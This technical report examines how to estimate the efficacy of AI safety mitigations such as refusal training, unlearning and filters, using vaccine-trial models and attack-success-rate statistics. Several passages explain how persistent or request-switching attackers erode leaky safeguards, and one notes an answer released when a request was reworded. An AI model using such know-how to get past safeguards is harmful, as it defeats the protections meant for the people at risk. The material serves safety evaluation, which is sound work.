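# Measuring how much an AI safety mitigation reduces harm when it is unclear how the mitigation works

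## What a mitigation can change, and what efficacy means

An AI safety mitigation is a change to an AI system or its surroundings that is meant to reduce harm. Examples include training a chatbot to decline dangerous questions, checking its answers with a filter, and closing the accounts of abusive users. Developers, regulators and outside testers want to know how much harm a mitigation prevents, and they often express this as efficacy, the fraction by which it reduces harm. Efficacy is hard to measure because two mitigations can get the same test score and still differ widely in how much they hinder a persistent attacker. They reduce harm in different ways, and the test may not show how each one works.

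In this report, a request is one harmful goal, such as building a phishing website, whether it comes from a test set or a real user. An attempt is one try at getting a request fulfilled, and a persistent user may make hundreds. A query is any prompt or task that someone gives the system, harmful or not, so we can count harmful attempts per thousand queries.

### Refusal training, unlearning and fixes after red teaming

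Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3. The model answered in full when a user framed a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance as an engineering calculation, but declined when a request for the same figures began with "tell me how to light". o3 had the knowledge to answer both requests, and whether it did so depended only on the wording.

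Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. A developer trains a finished model further so that, for example, it no longer gives correct answers about making a pathogen more dangerous. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses the term broadly, for later fine-tuning that removes knowledge, capabilities or behaviours, and warns that current methods for hazardous knowledge can be shallow or reversible. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues for a stricter meaning, in which the resulting model should at least approximately match one that never trained on the data in question, and should therefore lose any capability that came from those data. A method that preserves such a capability may still be useful, but on this view it is suppression or editing. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) combines the removal of knowledge with a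 refusal at the moment of use. A method called "unlearning" may therefore leave the capability in place.

In red-team mitigations, testers look for prompts that get past the safeguards (jailbreaks), and the developer then uses training or filters to stop them from working. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that its tests of GPT-5, together with a benchmark on attempts at persuasion, led OpenAI and Google to make fixes in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a routine version of this process at a hypothetical developer. The developer updates the assistant and its filters every 24 hours, training both on jailbreaks found on the internet, in the output filters or through a cash bounty. Such a fix may permanently block one jailbreak,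 or it may make a whole family of attacks somewhat less reliable, depending on how well the training generalises. The developer may not know which has happened.

### Three terms that a mitigation can lower

Expected harm is a product:

expected harm = number of harmful attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × severity of a success

Severity means the average harm over the attempts that succeed, so the product is exact even if the requests that succeed most easily also do the least harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three terms, which are standard in risk management, and splits the number of attempts into the number of actors and the attempts each makes per year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the scheme to AI-assisted cybercrime and distinguishes between a rise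 in the number of attacks, a rise in their chance of success, and a shift towards larger, better defended victims. A mitigation acts to lower these same terms.

| What the mitigation does | Example | Term that falls |
|---|---|---|
| Discourages or removes users | Identity checks, account bans, reports to the police | Number of harmful attempts |
| Stops some requests completely and leaves the rest alone (all-or-nothing) | A filter that catches every wording of certain requests | Chance of success, to zero for those requests |
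| Makes every attempt less likely to succeed (leaky) | A refusal habit that holds most of the time | Chance of success, by the same factor everywhere |
| Weakens what the system can do (capability-reducing) | Unlearning that really removes knowledge | Chance of success, severity, or both |
| Leaves out the dangerous detail | High-level answers in place of instructions | Severity |

The distinction between all-or-nothing and leaky protection comes from vaccine research. *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* (Edlefsen, 2014) calls a vaccine leaky if it lowers the risk of infection at each exposure, and all-or-none if it protects some recipients completely, however often they are exposed, and others not at all. For AI systems, requests correspond to recipients and attempts correspond to exposures. Protection can be leaky because language models usually choose their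 words partly at random, so the same prompt can be refused on one attempt and answered on another.

Many real cases will lie between the two. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* treats them as the extremes of a range that also includes vaccines giving some people partial protection and others none. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* finds that the choice of model can change the predicted number of infections averted by up to 30%, and that the all-or-nothing assumption always gives the more optimistic prediction.

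Severity is the term testers most easily overlook. Yuan and colleagues propose replacing plain refusal training with safe-completion training, which penalises outputs according to how harmful they are and rewards help that stays within the rules. They trained two models that differed only in which of these methods was used. On prompts with malicious intent, the two models gave unsafe answers about equally often, but those of the safe-completion model were milder. Counting only unsafe answers would therefore have shown almost no benefit from the new training. OpenAI's released models give an idea of how large the effect can be, although they also differ in other ways. On prompts about biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

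The terms can also trade off against each other. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, asked each of twelve commercial models 200 open-ended chemistry and biology questions. They calculated expected harm per question by multiplying each model's compliance rate by the average severity of its compliant answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-3.5-Turbo complied every time, with an average severity of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld answers to 10.5% of the questions, but the answers it gave were more harmful, with an average severity of 77.1. Expected harm was therefore almost equal, at 69.6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 69.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The testers fixed the number of attempts in advance, so a test of this design cannot detect a mitigation that works by discouraging people from trying.

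### Efficacy, estimand and estimator

Efficacy is one minus a ratio, for a stated measure of harm:

efficacy = 1 − (harm with the mitigation ÷ harm without it)

In the running example, each attempt on a system succeeds with probability 5% without the mitigation. The mitigation lowers the average probability to 1%, so its efficacy on the first attempt is 80%.

The estimand is the quantity we want to know, such as the share of misuse by real customers that the mitigation prevents in a year. The estimator is the calculation on data used to approximate it. For AI systems, the data are nearly always attack success rates. An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that a judge, which can be a person or a program, counts as fulfilled. ASR@N is the share fulfilled at least once in N attempts. One estimator of efficacy is one minus the ratio of the ASR with the mitigation to the ASR without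 it, but it may not be close to the estimand.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons use figures that estimate different things. In their example from medicine, a new treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than an old treatment's three-year survival rate. This doesn't show that the new treatment is better, however large the trial, because the two rates cover different periods. Such mismatches are common with attack success rates, partly because the name is misleading. The rate counts the goals that attackers reached and gives little information about how many attacks it took to reach them.

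### Four choices behind one figure

The 80% in the running example is an efficacy per attempt, and the efficacy per request, per user or per month may differ. For example, a ban on abusive accounts could halve the harm done in a month without changing the rate per attempt. Authors also use "attempt" for very different units. For Clymer and colleagues, a "misuse attempt" is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks, which could involve a great many prompts. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures in money instead, ranking four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of them reliably. These are all sensible units, but converting an efficacy from one to another requires further assumptions.

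Measured efficacy also depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack on a Llama 2 chat model and 0.31 for a rival attack. The study drew 392 responses per request for its own method and picked the most promising, but drew only one for the rival. If one response succeeds with a probability of just 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 may therefore be due as much to the number of attempts as to the quality of the attack. Comparing a system with and without a mitigation is misleading in the same way if the two sides get unequal numbers of attempts. Even with equal numbers, the efficacy can change as the attempts accumulate.

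Evaluators also have to choose what counts as a success. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the system without safeguards), whereas most success rates classify each answer as either a success or a failure. The threshold for success determines which term of the product appears to fall, the success rate or the severity. If a mitigation turns detailed instructions into vague ones, a strict judge records fewer successes, while a lenient judge records the same number of successes at a lower severity. The choice of test requests also affects the measured efficacy. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Answering such a question breaks no reasonable policy, yet the answer counts as a successful attack. A mitigation that correctly allows these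 answers will look weak on a test set with many such prompts.

The last choice is the comparison without the mitigation, which is often the hardest to obtain. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely evaluate both versions of a model. Sometimes no earlier version exists because the developer trained for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so the developer must build a "helpful-only" model for the test. If the comparison model still refuses some tasks, the test underestimates both the harm without the mitigation and the mitigation's efficacy. Bowen and colleagues note that the models in a Meta cybersecurity study still refused some tasks, although Meta had described them as tested "without guardrails".

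A better comparison is possible when a developer releases the same model with different levels of safeguards, as Anthropic did in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Testers with access to both could hold the underlying model constant, though they would be measuring only the additional safeguards and not every mitigation in the model. Murray and colleagues use a different baseline, a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. This baseline is for measuring what AI adds to the harm people can do by other means, and it should not replace the unprotected system in the ratio above.

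### Why the mechanism is often unknown

Suppose a tester has settled all four choices and finds that successes have fallen by 80%. The figure does not show why they fell, because a refusal, an answer blocked by a filter and an answer too poor to be useful each lower the score by the same amount. Bowen and colleagues point out that a refusal may come from the model's weights or from a separate classifier in front of the model. The developer can check which, but an outsider who reaches the system through a commercial interface sees only outputs.

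Jin and colleagues found that three of Anthropic's Opus models returned nothing, not even an error message, in 68% to 79% of the turns of their test conversations. They suspect a filter between the model and the user, which is plausible, but they could not inspect it. The models' ranking depends on how these empty replies are scored. On the 200 open-ended questions, Claude Opus 4.5 withheld 23% of its answers, and only 3.5% were refusals in words. When empty replies were counted as safe, it had the lowest expected harm of the twelve models, at 58.3, compared with 64.1 for GPT-5.5. When each empty reply was scored as an average harmful answer, Opus 4.5 rose to 73.0 and GPT-5.5 only to 66.3. The second calculation is deliberately pessimistic, since nobody outside Anthropic knows what the model would have written.

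Weakened answers are even harder to recognise, because they look like ordinary answers. In June 2026 Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 described safeguards that would make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the company said that the safeguards would not be visible to users and would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and two days after publication Anthropic (2026) revised the card, whose changelog now describes a switch to an Opus model instead. Under the original design, a tester who got a poor answer could not have been sure whether it was caused by a safeguard or by a limit of the model.

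Models that refuse equally often can also differ in ability. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models on chemistry questions that measure potentially dangerous knowledge, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15% of the requests, but o1 scored between 70% and 75% on the knowledge questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. An attacker who got past the refusals would gain more from o1, which the compliance figures don't show. Separate tests for lost capability can help, because a fall in the success rate from 5% to 1%, taken alone, is compatible with every mechanism that acts on the chance of success.

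## Why efficacy figures drift apart as attempts accumulate

A mitigation that completely blocks four in five requests has the same effect on a single attempt as one that makes every attempt five times less likely to succeed. In the running example, both lower the success rate from 5% to 1%. Their effects differ once attackers retry, and the measured efficacy then depends on how the tester calculates it. Epidemiologists first met this problem in vaccine trials, where participants may be exposed to an infection many times.

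### Two models of protection

Smith, Rodrigues and Fine set out the leaky and all-or-nothing models of vaccine protection in 1984. The difference between them matters because investigators usually cannot observe exposures. Instead, they compare the share of each group that has fallen ill by the end of the trial, called the attack rate.

*Measures of the Effects of Vaccination in a Randomly Mixing Population* (Haber, Longini and Halloran, 1991) uses a mathematical model of an outbreak to study all-or-nothing and leaky vaccines. It defines efficacy by the chance that an infected person passes the infection to a susceptible one. Comparing attack rates gives the correct efficacy for an all-or-nothing vaccine but underestimates it for a leaky one, because people who escape infection at one contact can still catch it at the next.

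Edlefsen compares a leaky vaccine, which halves the risk of infection per exposure, with an all-or-nothing vaccine, which fully protects half of its recipients. If everyone in a trial is exposed exactly once, the two vaccines prevent the same number of infections. But people exposed nine times have to escape infection nine times. If every exposure would infect an unvaccinated person, the leaky vaccine protects only 0.5^9 of these people, or 0.2%, while the all-or-nothing vaccine still protects half of them.

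The problem is worst for infections that people are often exposed to. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* reports that malaria researchers mostly settled on measures based on the time to first infection, because most participants are likely to have caught malaria by the end of a trial, which makes attack rates uninformative. However, Desai, Boily and colleagues (1999) warn in *Simulation studies of phase III clinical trials* that the traditional measures for HIV vaccines, whether they compare infection rates or cumulative infections, change over time depending on how the vaccine acts.

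Attackers can use a short script to send an AI system the same request thousands of times, which can be far more attempts than a person has exposures to a virus. The vaccine models are a natural starting point, but they apply to AI mitigations only by analogy. The formulas below follow from the models' assumptions, and only data can show whether a given case of refusal training or unlearning behaves like either model.

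### Success over many attempts

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds without the mitigation, and let r be the fraction of that chance that remains, on average, with the mitigation. In the running example, p is 5% and r is 0.2. Suppose for now that all requests are equally easy and that attempts succeed or fail independently.

Without the mitigation, a request stays unfulfilled only if all N attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. The share of requests that succeed at least once, ASR@N, is therefore:

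without the mitigation: 1 − (1 − p)^N

A leaky mitigation lowers the chance on every attempt from p to rp, so the same reasoning gives:

leaky: 1 − (1 − rp)^N

An all-or-nothing mitigation leaves a fraction r of the requests unprotected. Those succeed as often as before, and the rest never succeed:

all-or-nothing: r × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

After ten attempts per request, 40.1% of requests have succeeded without the mitigation, 9.6% with the leaky one and 8.0% with the all-or-nothing one, so the two mitigations still look similar. After 100 attempts, the shares are 99.4%, 63.4% and 19.9%. The leaky mitigation mostly delays success, raising the average number of attempts needed from 20 to 100. The all-or-nothing mitigation limits success to 20% of requests, however many attempts are made.

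### Three ways to calculate efficacy

The simplest calculation of efficacy is one minus the ratio of these cumulative shares. For the all-or-nothing mitigation, the expression in brackets cancels, which leaves 1 − r, or 80%, for every N. For the leaky mitigation, nothing cancels, and both shares approach 100% as N grows, so their ratio approaches one and the efficacy falls towards zero.

A tester can instead compare hazards. The hazard is the chance that an attempt succeeds, given that all earlier attempts at the same request failed. Without the mitigation it is always p, and with the leaky mitigation it is always rp, so the efficacy stays at 1 − r. With the all-or-nothing mitigation, the unprotected requests succeed one after another and drop out of the count, while the protected ones remain. Before attempt N, the requests still in play consist of the protected share, 1 − r, and the unprotected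 ones that have failed so far, r(1 − p)^(N−1). Only the latter can succeed, so the hazard is:

p × r(1 − p)^(N−1) ÷ [1 − r + r(1 − p)^(N−1)]

Dividing by p and subtracting from one gives the efficacy:

(1 − r) ÷ [1 − r + r(1 − p)^(N−1)]

This equals 1 − r on the first attempt and climbs towards 100%, although the mitigation itself never changes.

The remaining method gives every request all N attempts, even after one succeeds, and divides the total number of successes by the total number of attempts. The average success rate is p without the mitigation and rp with the leaky one. With the all-or-nothing mitigation, attempts succeed at rate p on a fraction r of the requests and never succeed on the rest, so the average is again rp. The efficacy is therefore 1 − r in both cases, whatever N is.

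| Running example | Mitigation | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that succeed at least once | None | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| | Leaky | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| | All-or-nothing | 1% | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Efficacy from cumulative shares | Leaky | 80% | 76% | 36% |
| | All-or-nothing | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Efficacy from the hazard on attempt N | Leaky | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| | All-or-nothing | 80% | 86% | 99.8% |
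| Efficacy from the average rate per attempt | Leaky | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| | All-or-nothing | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Neither mitigation changes in strength as attempts accumulate, despite the 36% for the leaky one and the 99.8% for the all-or-nothing one. The 99.8%, which is the hazard figure, is so high because it compares very different groups of requests. Of 1,000 requests without the mitigation, only about six are still unfulfilled before the hundredth attempt, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding on that attempt. With the all-or-nothing mitigation, 801 remain, but only one or two of them can ever succeed.

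Six requests are also far too few for a reliable estimate. Testers can reduce the noise by pooling all attempts up to each request's first success, much as vaccine trials divide infections by the years participants spend at risk. The pooled estimate is still 80% for the leaky mitigation. For the all-or-nothing mitigation, it rises from 83% at N = 10 to 95% at N = 100, drifting in the same direction as before but more slowly.

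*Vaccine Efficacy Estimands Implied by Common Estimators* (Fay, Follmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "constancy model" for the assumption under which an efficacy measure's true value does not depend on the length of the trial. Under the assumptions here, all-or-nothing protection keeps the cumulative figure constant, and leaky protection keeps the hazard figure constant. For measures based on the time to a person's first infection, Fay and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off between having a figure that holds for trials of any length and avoiding strong assumptions about how the vaccine works.

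They therefore stress choosing the measure before the trial, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. The same precaution makes sense for AI mitigations. For the all-or-nothing mitigation, a developer who chose the measure after 100 attempts could report an efficacy of 80%, 95% or 99.8%, all correctly calculated.

### When the choice of calculation matters

Fay and colleagues also note that the usual measures nearly agree when few people in the control group fall ill. For AI systems, the equivalent condition is a low cumulative success rate without the mitigation. When pN is small, 1 − (1 − p)^N is close to pN, so the ratio of the cumulative shares is close to r.

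The important quantity is therefore pN, the number of successes an attacker could expect without the mitigation. Suppose a better-defended system has a success rate of 0.01% per attempt, and a leaky mitigation lowers it to 0.002%. Cumulative efficacy is still 79.9% after 100 attempts, but it falls to 71% after 10,000 and about 14% after 100,000. A developer who stopped testing at 100 attempts would see almost no drift, while an attacker with an automated script could easily make more attempts than that.

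Once pN is large, the same published ASR@N figures can lead to very different efficacy estimates. Suppose a tester reports only that 99.4% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts without a mitigation and 63.4% with it. A reader who assumes all-or-nothing protection would estimate the efficacy at 36%. Another reader who assumes leaky protection would first calculate the chance of success per attempt, 1 − (1 − ASR@N)^(1/N), which is 5% without the mitigation and 1% with it, and then estimate the efficacy at 80%.

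*Interpretation and estimation of vaccine efficacy under heterogeneity* derives bounds of this kind for an outbreak of an acute disease. The upper bound assumes that the vaccine affects everyone equally, and the lower bound assumes that it protects some people completely and others not at all. The paper stresses that the two bounds have different biological meanings. For an AI system, the lower bound would be the share of requests that the mitigation stops for good, and the upper bound would be the reduction in the chance of success on each attempt. With results from ten attempts, the bounds in the running example are 76% and 80%, close enough that a reader could safely ignore which assumption holds.

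Working backwards to the success rate per attempt is also unreliable when nearly every request succeeds at least once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success without the mitigation, then in a test of 200 requests with 100 attempts each, there is about a 30% chance that all 200 requests succeed at least once. The formula then gives a success rate of 100% per attempt instead of 5%. Testers can avoid this problem by recording the attempt on which each request first succeeds, which takes almost no extra work.

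### Mitigations between the extremes

A developer may combine both kinds of protection. A filter might catch every version of some requests, while refusal training makes the others less likely to succeed. *Vaccination Programs for Endemic Infections* (Ragonnet, Trauer and colleagues, 2015) models vaccines that work this way. Some recipients get complete protection and the rest get partial protection, which together give a chosen overall efficacy.

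In the running example, such a mitigation could stop half of the requests completely and lower the success rate of the other half from 5% to 2%. The average success rate is then 1%, as before. The cumulative efficacy is 80% on the first attempt, 77% after ten attempts and 56% after 100. The values after ten and 100 attempts are between those for the two pure models. The efficacy never falls below 50%, because the mitigation stops half of the requests completely.

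*Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* proves that, for a given average efficacy per exposure, any vaccine protects at least as many people as a leaky one and at most as many as an all-or-nothing one. The same reasoning applies to attempts on an AI system. ASR@N counts each request once, so a second success on the same request doesn't raise it. The more a mitigation concentrates the remaining successes on a few requests, the more of them are repeats and the lower ASR@N is.

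The long-run result depends on the kind of mixture. *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* uses a different mixture, in which some people get partial protection and others get none. In the running example, the equivalent is a mitigation that lowers the success rate to 0.56% for nine requests in ten and leaves the tenth at 5%. The average is again 1%, and after 100 attempts the cumulative efficacy is 51%, close to the 56% of the other mixture. But after 1,000 attempts it is below 1%, compared with 50% for the mitigation that stops half of the requests completely. Two mitigations can therefore look nearly the same in a test of 100 attempts but differ greatly in efficacy against someone who makes 1,000.

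*Estimability and interpretation of vaccine efficacy using frailty mixing models* describes how to use data on when people fall ill to estimate both the share of people with near-complete protection and the degree of protection among the rest. The paper recommends fitting several models to the data. Whether such methods can separate the mechanisms of AI mitigations depends on how much requests differ in difficulty.

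### Users who try once and users who keep trying

So far every request has received the same number of attempts, as in a laboratory test, but real users differ widely in persistence. Edlefsen gives an example of a leaky vaccine that halves the risk of infection at each exposure. Without the vaccine, 4% of the low-risk group and 36% of the high-risk group, which has more exposures, become infected. With the vaccine, 2% and 20% do. The vaccine prevents half of the infections in the low-risk group but only about 44% in the high-risk group, even though it works equally well at each exposure in both.

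The gap can be much wider for AI systems. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 malicious users try their request once, and the other 100 try 100 times each. In the running example without the mitigation, about 45 of those who try once and 99 of the persistent users succeed, or 144 in total. With the leaky mitigation, about 9 and 63 succeed, or 72 in total. The efficacy over all users is only 50%, although it is 80% for the 900 who try once. The all-or-nothing mitigation would leave about 29 successful users and keep the efficacy at 80%.

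The leaky mitigation also raises persistent users' share of the successful users from 69% to 88%. Edlefsen finds the same shift in vaccine trials, where people at high risk make up a larger share of the infected in the vaccinated group than in the control group. If persistent users also tend to do more damage once they succeed, the mitigation reduces harm by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of successes.

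To predict the effect of a leaky mitigation on real misuse, a developer therefore needs to know both the efficacy per attempt and how many times users try. Without knowing the number of attempts, the developer could reasonably expect an efficacy anywhere from 36% to 80% in this example, depending on whether most users are persistent.

### Why the average rate is available for AI systems

Epidemiologists would also like to know the risk per exposure, but they can rarely measure it directly. *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines* (Halloran, Struchiner and Longini, 1997) ranks efficacy measures by the information they require. The most demanding measure compares infections per exposure, so investigators have to know who was infectious, when, and whom they met. Less demanding measures need only the times of infection, their order, or the final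 number of cases. Many studies use these because exposure data is often expensive or difficult to collect, and sometimes impossible.

Halloran and colleagues give an example in which the choice of measure made a large difference. A whooping cough vaccine trial in the 1930s recorded 52 cases among vaccinated children and 348 in the control group. The efficacy was 85% when measured by cases per year of observation. Among children known to have been exposed to whooping cough at home, 29 of 83 vaccinated children fell ill, compared with 143 of 160 unvaccinated ones, which gives an efficacy of 61%. A leaky vaccine could produce such a gap, since living with a sick sibling for weeks resembles many exposures in a row, but there may be other biological reasons.

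Researchers can control exposure in challenge trials, such as those in which healthy volunteers agree to be bitten by infectious mosquitoes. But an infection may leave a volunteer with some immunity, so another exposure would no longer test the same person in the same condition. Most vaccine trials therefore have no close equivalent to the average rate per attempt when testing continues after a success.

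AI systems present neither difficulty. The tester makes every attempt and so knows how many there were. Giving a harmful answer also does not change a language model for the next conversation, so the tester can continue after an attempt succeeds. This only works if each attempt starts in a new conversation, the developer does not update the system or close the tester's account during the test, and the system's answers vary at random. If the same prompt always produced the same answer, 100 repetitions would provide no more information than one.

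Continuing after a success takes more attempts, but it keeps the efficacy from drifting. Making 100 attempts at each of 1,000 requests takes 100,000 attempts, whereas stopping at the first success would take about 20,000 without the mitigation in the running example. The average rate avoids the compromise that Fay and colleagues describe because it includes successes after the first, while measures based on first infections leave out later ones.

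However, the average is only a more precise estimate of the success rate on a single attempt, so it does not measure what a persistent attacker can achieve. It also does not show how the mitigation works. With 1,000 requests and 100 attempts each, both mitigations in the running example allow about 1,000 successes, but the leaky one spreads them over 634 requests, while the all-or-nothing one concentrates them on 199. A tester who publishes only the average leaves out this difference, which the test recorded.

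The appropriate figure depends on how the harm arises. If someone uses a chatbot to write fraudulent messages, each additional message can defraud another person, so the total number of successes matters and the average rate is a sensible basis for efficacy. If someone wants instructions for making a weapon, the first complete answer causes most of the harm and the next ten add little, so the cumulative share is a closer measure of the harm. By that measure, the leaky mitigation allows more than three times as much harm after 100 attempts as the all-or-nothing one. The hazard measures only how likely someone who has failed so far is to succeed on the next attempt.

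### Where the comparison with vaccines fails

Infections spread from person to person, so a vaccine also protects people who never receive it. Many published comparisons of leaky and all-or-nothing vaccines include this effect. Ragonnet and colleagues, for instance, model vaccines with 70% efficacy and find that the all-or-nothing vaccine reduces disease across the population by 70% and the leaky one by 63%. When a first infection gives partial immunity, the difference can vanish, with both vaccines reducing disease by 98%.

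Blocking one person's request for a phishing website does not make another person's request less likely to succeed, so the sizes of these population effects do not carry over to AI systems. In AI systems, the gap between the two models comes only from repeated attempts. The closest parallel to contagion is users sharing a working jailbreak, but sharing it changes the chance of success, which the formulas above hold fixed.

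A more important difference is that attackers choose their attempts. People do not usually seek out an infection, and in a blinded trial they do not know whether they have received the vaccine. Halloran and colleagues describe a hypothetical unblinded trial in which the vaccine halves the risk per exposure and each group has 5,000 members. The unvaccinated group has 1,000 exposures and 100 infections. The vaccinated participants feel safe and double their contacts, so they have 2,000 exposures and also 100 infections. The equal infection counts make the vaccine appear useless, although its efficacy per exposure is still 50%.

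Attackers can tell when they have been refused, and the natural response is to try again. In the running example, someone who makes ten attempts without the mitigation has a 40.1% chance of succeeding at least once. With the leaky mitigation, it takes 51 attempts to reach the same probability. If attempts are quick and carry little risk, attackers may make five times as many, and the harm will barely fall despite an efficacy of 80% per attempt. If each attempt takes hours of work or risks the loss of an account, the same mitigation could deter many attackers. A test with a fixed number of attempts cannot show which of these will happen.

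Repeating a blocked request doesn't help against the all-or-nothing mitigation, but attackers can ask for something else. Suppose a fraudster would accept any of five schemes, and the mitigation has an independent 80% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one scheme remains open is then 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, and if one is open, a fraudster who makes 100 attempts at each scheme is almost certain to succeed. A mitigation that is all-or-nothing for each request is therefore leaky with respect to the fraudster's overall goal, and its cumulative efficacy falls as the fraudster tries more schemes.

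## When some requests are easier than others

The formulas so far give every request the same chance of success, but real requests differ widely. A chatbot might write an insulting poem on every other attempt and explain how to make a nerve agent on one attempt in 100,000. With such differences, the hazard-based efficacy of a leaky mitigation is no longer constant, and a test with few attempts poorly predicts what happens after many.

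### Depletion

Suppose a test set contains 100 easy requests, which succeed on 9% of attempts, and 100 hard ones, which succeed on 1%. The average success rate is 5%, as in the running example. A leaky mitigation divides every request's success rate by five, to 1.8% for the easy requests and 0.2% for the hard ones. The tester makes up to 50 attempts at each request and stops when one succeeds.

Without the mitigation, only about one easy request and 60 hard ones are still unfulfilled after 50 attempts. With it, about 40 easy and 90 hard requests remain. The next attempt has an average chance of success of 1.1% without the mitigation and 0.7% with it, so the measured efficacy is 38%, even though the mitigation still lowers each request's chance by 80%. The measured figure is lower because almost all the requests left without the mitigation are hard, while many of those left with it are easy.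 This shift in the mix of remaining requests is called depletion.

Gomes, Gordon and Lalloo (2016), in *Clinical trials*, describe the same effect in vaccine research. People at high risk fall ill first, and faster in the control group. The illness rate among the remaining participants therefore falls faster in that group, and the vaccine seems to weaken. Gomes and colleagues model the differences in risk with a gamma distribution, a family of skewed distributions for positive quantities.

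Applied to AI systems, the model gives each request a chance of X × p per attempt, where p is the average chance and X varies between requests with a mean of 1. If X follows a gamma distribution with a variance of 1, most requests are harder than average and a few are much easier. Let x = pN be the number of successes expected without the mitigation when an average request gets N attempts. For small chances, the share of requests still unfulfilled after N attempts is:

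average of e^(−xX) = 1 ÷ (1 + x)

The average X among these remaining requests is also 1 ÷ (1 + x), so the hazard has fallen from p to p ÷ (1 + x). With a leaky mitigation, rx takes the place of x, and the hazard is rp ÷ (1 + rx). The hazard-based efficacy is therefore:

1 − r(1 + x) ÷ (1 + rx)

In the running example, p is 5% and r is 0.2, so x reaches 1 after 20 attempts and 10 after 200.

| Leaky mitigation, unequal requests | First attempt | After 20 attempts (x = 1) | After 200 attempts (x = 10) |
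|---|---|---|---|
| Still unfulfilled without the mitigation | 100% | 50% | 9% |
| Still unfulfilled with it | 100% | 83% | 33% |
| Chance on the next attempt without it | 5% | 2.5% | 0.45% |
| Chance on the next attempt with it | 1% | 0.83% | 0.33% |
| Efficacy from the hazard | 80% | 67% | 27% |

The mitigation has not weakened, though a developer who saw only the last row might conclude that attackers had learned to get around it. The efficacy falls further when the requests differ more. With a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, it would be 53% at x = 10, and with equal requests it would stay at 80%.

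Efficacy calculated from cumulative shares also falls, but in the long run it falls more slowly when some requests are easier than others. After 200 attempts it is 27% here, compared with 13% when all requests are equally easy, because many hard requests are still unfulfilled and the mitigation can still affect them. Only the average rate per attempt, which drops no requests, still gives an efficacy of 80%.

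Differences in difficulty between requests can also affect the cumulative efficacy of an all-or-nothing mitigation. If the mitigation blocks 80% of requests regardless of difficulty, its cumulative efficacy stays at 80%. In the gamma example, blocking only the easiest 44% of requests is enough to lower the average success rate by 80%, but the other 56% eventually succeed, so the cumulative efficacy falls towards 44%.

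Gomes and colleagues compared their model with data on vaccines against tuberculosis, rotavirus and malaria. For all three, efficacy was lower in places where the disease was more common, and a curve with only two parameters, the protection per exposure and the variance of risk, could reproduce the trend. The researchers accept that biological differences between places may explain part of the trend. In AI testing, a strong attack is the equivalent of a common disease, and it raises p and therefore x. If testers stop at the first success, the same mitigation can look weaker against a strong attack than against a weak one, even if it cuts the chance of success per attempt by the same factor in both tests.

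### How hard requests shape the success rate

There is good evidence that requests differ this much in practice. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed repeated attacks on several leading models, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. For each request, the chance that all N attempts fail shrank exponentially with N, as the formula (1 − p)^N predicts. But the average of this chance over all requests generally shrank much more slowly, roughly in proportion to a negative power of N.

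The slow decline comes from a minority of requests with a very low chance of success. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows such a power law when the density of requests near a zero chance of success is itself a power law, and that the reverse also holds under mild conditions. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same relation for models that make repeated attempts at solving problems. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreaking data because every request succeeded within the attempts allowed. Without a group of very hard requests, its success rate rose faster than a power law.

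The hardest requests determine how much an attacker gains from making ten times as many attempts. After ten attempts, a request that succeeds half the time is almost as likely to have succeeded at least once as a request that always succeeds. But if two requests have a 0.1% and a 0.001% chance of success per attempt, their chances of having succeeded at least once still differ greatly after 1,000 attempts.

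### Predicting many attempts from few

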